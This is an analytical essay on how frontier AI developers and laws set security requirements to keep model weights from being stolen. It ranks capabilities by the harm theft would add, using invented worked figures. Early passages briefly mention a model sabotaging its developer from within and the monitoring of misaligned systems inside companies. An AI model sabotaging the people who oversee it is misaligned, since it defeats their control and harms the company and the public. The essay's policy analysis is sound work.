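The main text of the standard listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, but a footnote limited this to "basic" insider risk, meaning staff who had no access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore excluded the staff best placed to copy the weights. Before version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for states. It widened the exclusion in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 protections.

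Anthropic gave a different reason for each threshold. For weapons, it worried more about widespread jailbreaks than about theft, and argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model would not change the risk much. For AI research, it argued that the danger was mainly a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stolen weights. The argument about weapons is weak, because a single employee could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by publishing its weights. Having few capable employees does lower the probability that one will do this, but one success would do as much harm as a theft by criminals.

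Anthropic left the most capable states out of scope because further tests were supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Those tests had to assume that an attacker might steal the weights, so testers used versions without safety training and allowed for improvements a thief might make later. But Anthropic counted only improvements available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. A state with its own AI researchers could get more out of a stolen model than the tests showed, so the evidence for leaving states out was weakest for those with the most advanced AI programmes.

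The standard also listed what Anthropic had to show: a threat model, strong access controls, protection of its software supply chain, monitoring, and independent audits. Anthropic expected this work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. In October 2024, it had described its plans in more detail, including approval from more than one person before any access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

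The policy was much vaguer above ASL-3, and Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers. A model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic thought it might need more. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 security for a model that substantially helped moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

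Version 2.2 had force because it set out what Anthropic had to do if it missed a standard. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a purpose-built isolated network. If those were impossible, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model of comparable or greater capability until the security was in place. Training could resume once the security standard was met, even if the safeguards for public release were not ready. That order makes sense because a model becomes worth stealing during training, before any customer uses it.

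### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Its current policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Show that theft will not make individuals and small teams much more dangerous; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
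| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | Restrict and monitor what AI systems can do inside the company; no numbered level |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research; comprehensive records of AI development, which AI systems check for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4; strong protection against insiders |

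Anthropic thus recommends SL4 at two thresholds, novel weapons and automated research, but does not commit itself to SL4 at either. For known weapons, its commitment goes further than its recommendation, because ASL-3 covers organised criminals and corporate spies, while the recommendation mentions only opportunistic theft.

The recommendation for automated research is much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. A developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic suggests internal restrictions that would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic also wants protection against users and thieves backed by top-tier states. SL4 only roughly matches that aim, because RAND reserved SL5 for the most capable states' top-priority operations.

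Anthropic said it made the change mainly because, although it had carried out ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, it feared that higher levels would be impossible without help from governments and other companies. As an example, it quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but said this would defeat their purpose.

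That quotation supports the argument less than it seems to. The old policy required protection against state-level attackers, and the new policy recommends SL4, so the difficulty of reaching SL5 does not show that either standard is out of reach. RAND has also since become more optimistic about SL5 for running trained models. Anthropic's argument is stronger for research, where tight isolation would slow the work that keeps the company competitive.

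Anthropic also now prefers that a developer prove its security is good enough by making a strong argument about the attackers it has to resist. It says that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future capabilities. An argument is easier than a list to adapt to new kinds of attack, but harder to audit. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it would like independent bodies to judge these arguments.

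Critics objected to the loss of older promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before the next level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays in some situations that depend on its competitors, and the company can still choose to pause in others.

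In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. A comparable finding would have required at least ASL-4 security under version 2.2 of its policy. The present policy instead triggers Anthropic's plans for security research, monitoring and outside review, along with an SL4 recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company was putting off training by at least six weeks. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, summarised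 it as a delay to the model's release. The difference matters greatly to a security team because nobody can steal weights that do not yet exist, whereas a model awaiting release is already on the company's servers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

OpenAI sets security requirements by the capability level a model reaches, whatever the subject area. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches High capability needs security controls that meet a High standard. The framework lists types of control, such as threat modelling, layered defences and access management. It does not match High to one of RAND's security levels, so a reader cannot tell from the label whether OpenAI intends to stop a criminal gang or a state.

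Version 2 contained no finished security standard for the Critical threshold. Instead, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. This rule prevents OpenAI from continuing under an old standard that might be too weak, but it leaves the new standard to be written when the company is under pressure to continue.

OpenAI reached that point with Astra in September 2026, when it was already revising the framework. Version 2 is therefore a poor guide to Astra's current protection, and the label Critical alone does not show which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

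### Security duties in law

Governments have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform such rules. Unlike the voluntary commitments, the legal duties apply to a developer or model before anyone has found a dangerous capability.

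In the EU, security requirements depend mainly on how much computation was used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The provider of such a model must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice.

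Each company that signs the code sets a security goal, which names the attackers it means to resist, based on what its models can do now and what it expects them to do. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code does not automatically require protection against the strongest states, but a signatory that expects them to attack must take them into account. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing them would give a thief little new.

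California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers every attacker without ranking them. A company that trains its largest model with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but below California's threshold.

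New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| Source | What triggers the duty | Security it calls for | Attackers it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Capability; for one threshold, an observed acceleration | 2+, 3 or 4, as a recommendation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+; otherwise RAND's classes |
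| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability | ASL-3, with ASL-4 still to come | A detailed list, with exclusions |
| Anthropic, present policy | Capability, how people use the model, or the pace of progress | ASL-3 or research goals for itself; up to SL4 for the industry | From individuals and small teams to top-tier states |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Capability | A High standard; a halt at Critical until a standard exists | No class specified |
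| EU code of practice | Mainly training compute; capability shapes the goal | Whatever meets the company's security goal | At least non-state outsiders and insiders |
| California and New York | Training compute and revenue | A published description of security practices | Internal and external parties |

If a security requirement depends on the computing power used in training, a company can calculate whether it will apply before training starts and prepare its defences before there is a model to steal, whereas a dangerous capability becomes apparent only when somebody tests the model. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

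The laws also do less than their wording might suggest to make voluntary recommendations binding. California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer decides much of what that framework contains. Anthropic meets its legal requirements through separate compliance documents, so this rule does not by itself make its SL4 recommendation binding.

### Whether the reasoning holds

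Most of these policies are based on the argument that security should increase as a model becomes more capable, because theft removes the model's safeguards, some of the resulting harms cannot be undone, and stronger attackers want stronger capabilities. The conclusion is sensible, but each premise supports a narrower claim than developers sometimes draw from it.

*Theft removes safeguards.* This is the best supported of the three. Anthropic noted in 2025 that if outsiders had a model's weights, the model might be unable to pass Anthropic's misuse tests at all, because the outsiders could probably remove its safeguards easily.

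An attacker gains more from stealing a model when its safeguards work well. Suppose the safeguards stop nine out of ten people who try to misuse the model. Theft removes those safeguards and raises the share who succeed from 10% to 100%, a tenfold increase. If the safeguards stop only one in ten, theft raises the share from 90% to 100%, so the attacker gains little. Better safeguards therefore make security more important, and a developer that improves only its filters gives attackers a stronger reason to target its servers.

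The premise also fits some capabilities better than others. A developer can try to block requests about nerve agents, but it sells its models to people who write software and do research, including AI research, so there may be few safeguards on AI research for a thief to remove. The weights are still worth protecting for other reasons, because a thief would gain unlimited use, freedom to modify the model, and perhaps access to a version that the company has not released.

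*Some harms cannot be undone.* Theft is irreversible for every model, so its irreversibility does not help identify which models need SL4. Whether the damage can be repaired depends on the capability. Deaths from a pandemic are permanent, whereas people can repair a computer network after an attack. Anthropic argued that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset wider access to weapons of mass destruction.

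Google DeepMind applies this distinction to hacking when it relies on automated defence. The same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's maker, who can then release a fix. But the fix protects only those who install it, and a hospital may take months to update its machines. Defenders also need access to a comparable model before the thief uses the stolen one. If the developer has restricted its strongest hacking model to a few organisations, most potential victims will not have that access. The argument for relying on automated defence is more convincing when many defenders have had a capability for a year than when only one company has it.

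Developers decide which attackers to protect a capability from by assuming that stronger attackers want stronger capabilities. This is the weakest premise in their reasoning, because thieves may publish stolen weights, sell them or lose them to someone else instead of keeping them for their own use. Both ASL-3 and Google DeepMind's level for weapons rely on a version of this premise. The argument is that novices gain most from help with known weapons and cannot steal weights from a well-defended company, so protection against the strongest thieves is unnecessary.

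A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance of stealing a model and would certainly put it into the hands of novices. States have a 10% chance of stealing it and want it only for their own research, but lose control of one stolen copy in 20. The chance that novices get the model through a state is then

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

In this example, which uses invented figures, people who would misuse the model are half as likely to get it through a state as through criminals, even though no state wants that to happen. A developer that left states out of its threat model because they did not need the model's help would miss a third of the risk.

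Strong attackers also have reasons to steal a model that are unrelated to the threshold it has crossed. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation were mostly after coding, reasoning and tool use. A model's weights contain all of its capabilities, so a state that steals them for the model's programming skill also gets any help the model can give with weapons. A developer should therefore plan for the strongest attacker that *any* of the model's capabilities would attract, which may not be the attacker specified for the threshold.

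It is reasonable to expect states to attack a model that could replace a company's researchers, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use this reasoning to arrive at SL4 as the appropriate security level. But it doesn't follow that states will leave weaker models alone.

*The protection is worth its cost.* The common argument needs this premise too, though developers seldom spell it out. Google DeepMind comes closest, and mentions costs to innovation at four of its five thresholds, but puts no figure on them. In simple terms, a security measure is worth having if

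fall in the chance of theft × harm from theft > cost of the measure

Suppose a security measure costs $500 million and reduces the chance of theft from 2% to 1%. It pays for itself if the theft would do more than $50 billion of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the measure would be justified for a model that was likely to cause such harm once stolen.

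A developer may weigh these amounts differently, because it pays the whole $500 million and loses time to its competitors, while most of the $50 billion falls on other people. A policy that weighs security against innovation therefore has to specify whose costs and whose losses it counts. Neither California's law nor the EU's code sets a fixed level of protection, so the companies that pay for the security still largely decide how much to provide.

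## Ranking capabilities by what theft would add

Most developers cannot give every model the strongest protection, so they have to decide which capabilities would do the most damage if stolen. A capability threshold is only a partial guide, because the damage also depends on who steals the model.

What matters is the added harm, meaning the harm an attacker could do with a stolen capability beyond what the same attacker could do without the theft:

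added harm = harm with the stolen capability − harm without it

The second term covers everything else the attacker has, including its own experts, open-weight models, ordinary accounts on closed models and imitations made by distillation. Added harm shrinks as freely available models improve, unlike uplift measured against a fixed baseline.

To estimate added harm from uplift, a defender also needs to know how many groups would try and how much harm a success would do. Suppose ten groups a year attempt to make a known weapon, a stolen model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success kills 5,000 people. The expected added harm is 10 × 0.02 × 5,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. These figures are invented, and in practice a defender would have to guess each one.

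The ranking then comes from adding up the attackers:

expected loss per year = sum over attackers of (yearly chance of successful theft × added harm)

The yearly chance covers all of an attacker's attempts in that year, so it is higher for attackers who keep trying.

### A worked example

The example has two kinds of attacker and three capabilities. **Every number in it is invented**, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

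| Capability | Added harm: criminal or terrorist group | Added harm: state |
|---|---|---|
| Biological help for novices | 100 | 5 |
| Cyber operations | 40 | 30 |
| AI research automation | 2 | 100 |

| Security level | Yearly chance of theft: group | Yearly chance of theft: state |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| SL3 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| SL4 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

For biological help at SL2, the group contributes 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the state contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4, for a total of 34. The other entries in the table use the same calculation.

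| Capability | Loss at SL2 | Loss at SL3 | Loss at SL4 | Share removed by moving from SL2 to SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological help for novices | 34 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 87% |
| Cyber operations | 36 | 15.8 | 3.1 | 56% |
| AI research automation | 80.6 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 38% |

Biological help ranks last at every level once the defender accounts for the chance of theft, because the people who would do the most harm with it are also the people whom security stops most easily. If the defender simply added the two harm figures for each capability, biological help would rank first with 105, just ahead of AI research with 102.

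Ranking capabilities by loss is different from ranking them by how much loss better security would remove. Moving from SL2 to SL3 removes almost the same amount for either capability, 29.5 units of biological loss and 30.6 units of AI research loss. Moving from SL3 to SL4 removes only 3.8 more units of biological loss, but another 40 units of AI research loss. On these numbers, a company could reasonably stop at SL3 if its model helps novices with weapons but is no use for research, but not if it has automated its research.

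If one model has all three capabilities, a thief who steals it gets all of them. The total loss for that model is about 70 at SL3 and 14 at SL4, and AI research accounts for roughly 70% of the difference. The ranking is therefore most useful when a developer has several models with different abilities, or wants to know which new capability should prompt higher security.

The SL2 and SL3 columns are closest to present conditions. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices, told the Financial Times that neither company has fully reached SL3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

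### If a state loses its copy

The example so far assumes that each thief keeps what it steals. Suppose instead that a state's stolen copy reaches a criminal or terrorist group one time in five. At SL3, the group then has another route to the model, with a yearly chance of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the biological loss, which rises from 4.5 to 14.5. (The sum slightly overstates the loss, because it counts the harm twice if a group steals the model and also receives the state's copy.)

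The order of the three capabilities stays the same at SL3, since cyber operations rise to 19.8 and AI research barely moves. But the main reason to protect the biological capability is now theft by states, which accounts for 12.5 of the 14.5 units, although states themselves have little use for the capability. SL4 also becomes much more valuable, because it now removes 11.8 units of biological loss, up from 3.8.

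The one-in-five rate is invented, but a leak would not require carelessness. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says most of China's AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download. If a state gave stolen weights to such a company, and the company used them to improve a model it then published, novices could obtain some of the capability without anyone intending to arm them.

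### How long a stolen capability stays scarce

A thief's advantage lasts until an equivalent model becomes freely available. People commonly remove the safeguards from open-weight models. CBS News reported that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models altered this way, returned more than 8,000 results. A group that waits for an open-weight equivalent can therefore get much the same model as it would by stealing one.

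If the equivalent appears after *L* months, and *L* is less than 12, the share of the year's added harm that remains is

*L* ÷ 12

With a lag of four months, this is one third, so the losses at SL3 fall to 1.5 for biological help, 5.3 for cyber operations and 16.7 for AI research. Anyone could still do the rest of the harm without a theft, so better security at the developer cannot prevent it.

The formula assumes that the theft happens on release day, at the start of the year, and that the harm is spread evenly over the year. If theft is equally likely on any day of the year, it will often happen after the equivalent is available. Counting only harm within that year, the remaining share is one ninth. Theft before release gives the thief a longer period of exclusive use. If someone steals a model three months before launch and the open-weight equivalent appears four months after launch, the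 thief has seven months of exclusive use. Protection is therefore most valuable while a model is new, and especially while only the developer's staff can use it.

### Measurements of the open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. The confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so a gap between two individual models is much less certain than the average gap.

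Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both kinds on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On a simulated corporate network, where the full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

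A separate Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in offensive hacking by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier.

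| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models across dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| AISI, models from most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
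| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open-weight models have now, whereas a thief's advantage depends on how long open-weight models will take to reach the stolen model's level. The two figures agree if progress is steady but may differ after a sudden jump by the closed models, so a defender should not put one of these numbers straight into the formula. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open-weight model that good will be available.

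Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had observed. AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match these advances. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, though the first capable open-weight reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's.

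The lag also seems to be longer on the hardest work. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model at its release.

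Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it, because people often run open-weight models on them through outside hosting services, which may degrade performance. If the paper's estimate is right, a general lag of four months becomes nearly eight, and the share of added harm that remains rises from a third to almost two thirds.

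Four months is thus a reasonable lower figure for planning, and a cautious defender would also try eight and twelve. Applying the same lag to every capability shrinks all the losses by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, but using different lags can change it. If an equivalent for AI research arrived after three months and one for hacking took a year, the AI research loss at SL3 would be 12.5 and the hacking loss would still be 15.8. None of these estimates covers the lag for biological weapons or AI research, and AISI warns against generalizing from hacking to anything else.

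### When the harm is not spread evenly

The assumption that harm accumulates at the same rate all year fits none of the three capabilities well.

With hacking, the early months probably matter most, because the thief can attack systems before their owners have had time to find the flaws with a comparable model. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and a theft takes that time away. Attacks can also follow soon after a flaw is discovered. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. The first four months of a lead in hacking may therefore account for more than a third of a year's harm.

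Biological weapons take longer to develop, so a four-month lead adds less. A group that needs eight months to obtain materials and master the laboratory work could have waited for the free model and finished four months later. The theft mainly brings the attack forward, which would add more harm if a vaccine or a detection system were due to be ready in those four months.

AI research differs from both because a thief who spends four months using a stolen model to develop a better one still has the better one after an equivalent of the original appears online. The thief's lead could grow if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, but it may be no more than four months if research soon runs into a shortage of computing power or experimental data.

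### Who could use a stolen model

Added harm also depends on whether the thief can afford to run the model. At commercial prices, even a small group could afford many runs. AISI's attempts on the simulated networks used up to 100 million tokens each. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with $10,000 could make more than 100 runs at the highest of these prices. To run a stolen model, it would have to rent suitable servers, which could cost more than a commercial service and would risk attracting attention. These obstacles are temporary, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards have tended to match frontier performance within a year.

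Biological advice needs still less computing power, since one person can ask only so many questions in a day. The scarce resources are materials, equipment and practical skill. This supports giving groups a high number for biological help, if the models really do help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Neither finding shows that a novice with a model can produce a weapon, so a figure of 100 reflects how bad a success would be more than how likely it is.

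The figure of 5 for states applies only to known weapons and to states that already employ specialists. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist, as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes, might add much more, so it belongs in a separate row.

Hacking is the capability that both kinds of attacker most clearly want. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated actors already use AI in their operations. The example gives states a slightly lower figure than groups because states already have skilled hackers. But those hackers could also use a stolen model more effectively, so a reader who gives this more weight could reasonably reverse the two figures.

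AI research is different because it takes large-scale computing power. The thief has to run many copies of the model and carry out the experiments they propose. A criminal group cannot do this, so it gets only 2 in the example. Few states are serious candidates, and even they are unequally equipped. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

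### Why AI research may be the main prize for states

Thiergart and colleagues expect that as an AI company approaches full automation of its research, its frontier models will be worth more for doing that research than for serving customers. Such models could improve AI rapidly and repeatedly, with large economic and geopolitical consequences, which gives states strong reasons to acquire them. For similar reasons, Google DeepMind recommends its highest security level for models that can automate AI research.

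This argument is persuasive about what a state would want. Someone who steals an automated researcher might get improved versions of every capability, including hacking, rather than the hacking ability alone that a stolen hacking model would provide. The distillation campaigns are also some evidence of demand, since they targeted skills that AI researchers need. But a company needs the same skills to sell a good coding assistant, so the campaigns do not prove that anyone was after automated research.

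Specialists consider theft by states a leading concern. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance. This is evidence that states are likely to attack, but it gives little indication of which capability they would target.

A developer's own interests may also lead it to rank AI research higher. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. That fraction probably differs between capabilities. If a rival obtains an automated researcher, the developer loses much of its lead, whereas most of the harm from a biological attack falls on people with no connection to the company. A ranking based on a company's own losses would therefore put AI research even further ahead. The formula should count harm to society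 as a whole.

### The case against putting it first

The figure of 100 for AI research is much harder to defend than the others. Hacking and biological weapons cause damage directly, but automated research causes damage only if it leads to a stronger model, the thief then uses that model harmfully or loses control of it, and the thief would not have built something similar soon anyway. If the worst outcome would cause 1,000 units of harm and the theft makes it 10 percentage points more likely, the added harm is 100. Nobody has the evidence to choose between 10 percentage points and 2, and using 2 reduces the added harm to 20 and the expected loss at SL3 to 10, below the 15.8 for hacking.

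If the example's other numbers stay the same, AI research ranks first at SL3 as long as a state's added harm is above about 32. That harm can fall to 32 for several reasons.

If the gain from a stolen researcher were proportional to the thief's computing power, and 100 were the right value for a country with America's supply, the value for a country with a sixteenth as much would be only about 6. The loss at SL3 would be about 3, less than for biological help. These estimates are probably too low, because a thief can concentrate its computing power on one project, and Chinese companies have stayed within about six months of American ones despite the shortage. But 80,000 Hours argues that they could not have kept up without American help, and its title refers to the American chips on which China's AI depends. On that view, limiting the supply of chips would also limit what a thief could do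 with the weights.

Theft adds less when the attacker can obtain the capability another way. A state that can have a similar model in six months gains six months from a theft, and perhaps less if its companies can distil the model in the meantime. The distillation campaigns that the US agencies described drew on models from four American developers, according to eSecurity Planet, so an imitator need not depend on any one of them. How much distillation reduces the harm added by theft depends on how well it works. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at exploiting software than at other tasks. If distillation transfers common skills better than rare ones, stealing the weights would still add a good deal.

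The example assumes that a thief who steals the weights also gains the model's ability to speed up AI research. If the speed-up also depends on the developer's workflows, as Google DeepMind thinks, the thief may gain much less. This objection would be weaker if the model could fully automate AI research, because it could then rebuild the workflows itself.

Criminals and states already use AI for hacking, while the most valuable form of automated research may not exist yet. A security team that has to choose this month might therefore sensibly protect its best hacking model first. But delaying work on protecting automated research is risky, because strong security takes longer to build than a new model takes to train.

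These objections leave the order of the capabilities uncertain, but they do not change the share of the loss that better security removes in the example. For a capability that only states can use, moving from SL2 to SL3 cuts the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.5, which removes 37.5% of the loss whether the added harm is 10 or 1,000. For a capability that only groups can use, the same move removes about 93%. The size of the harm determines how much to spend, but the choice between SL3 and SL4 depends first on who would want the capability, which is easier to judge than how much harm a stolen researcher would do.

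The result still depends on the invented chances of theft, especially the assumption that SL3 stops most groups but only about half of states. Nevo objected to Google DeepMind's original choice of SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, because that level does not stop criminal syndicates. In the example, SL2 leaves a biological loss of 34, 30 of it from groups. Google DeepMind considers it likely that terrorist groups could never mount a theft that defeats SL2. If so, the 30 would be close to zero and SL2 would be good enough. Most of the disagreement is therefore about one number, the 0.3 in the table of theft chances, and the answer may change as AI makes hacking cheaper.

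## Capabilities and attacks the thresholds leave out

The ranking above covers only theft, and it compares only three capabilities that already have thresholds. A defender who planned only around the thresholds would overlook other capabilities that states want, as well as attacks that change or disable a model without copying it.

### Codebreaking

On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. The agency urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which should resist attacks from both today's computers and future quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*, the NSA also advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

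In a separate joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two statements could both be true if the weaknesses are hard to exploit or affect few systems, but outsiders cannot tell which is the case. A US official declined to say which companies had found the weaknesses but said the warning did not concern the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company knew some of the details and called the matter "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*.

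Anthropic's published work gives a better idea of what models can do. In July 2026 the company described weaknesses in two systems. One was a simplified version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, the full version of which protects much of the internet. Experts saw no immediate risk to anyone's passwords or bank account, according to Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*. The other was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. CyberScoop reported that a model working with a human researcher found a shortcut that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it would reduce an attack from, for example, 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times less work.

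A threat model for codebreaking covers both the AI model that can find a weakness and the finding itself. A finding may fit on a few pages, so it is as hard to confine as an algorithmic insight. CBS News notes that any codebreaking method the AI companies discover may be vulnerable to theft.

A stolen method for breaking current encryption would most help a state that has already recorded large amounts of encrypted traffic, which the NSA says adversaries are doing. Upgrading to post-quantum encryption protects new messages but not those recordings. Officials hope to finish the upgrade by 2031. If a state records a message in 2026 that stays sensitive for 20 years, the stolen method could still do harm in 2045, even if everyone upgrades on time.

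No threshold in Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's policy mentions codebreaking. The hacking thresholds come closest, because a hacker could break encryption to get into protected systems. But OpenAI's two hacking levels describe attacks on real targets and flaws that are useful in such attacks. A model that made a theoretical attack on encryption a thousand times faster might meet neither level if the attack still needed more computing power than anyone has.

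Anthropic has no hacking threshold, but its threshold for automated research would cover cryptography. It applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. For now, the company tests only for AI research. The threshold also requires a model to replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work, and one researcher using a model could find an important cryptographic weakness long before models can do that.

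Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a second, more flexible catch-all. They have to cover the threats in the policy "at a minimum" and explain how the company chose which threats to assess, so it could add codebreaking without rewriting its thresholds. But this doesn't require Anthropic to act on a new danger.

OpenAI's rules make it harder to add a capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that a capability must pass: its danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Codebreaking might fail the measurability test, because evaluators can check whether a model rediscovers a known weakness but can't write scoring criteria for one that no human has found. Requiring measurement makes sense when a threshold decides whether a company may release a model, but for security it leaves out the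 discoveries that are hardest to predict.

### Persuasion and surveillance

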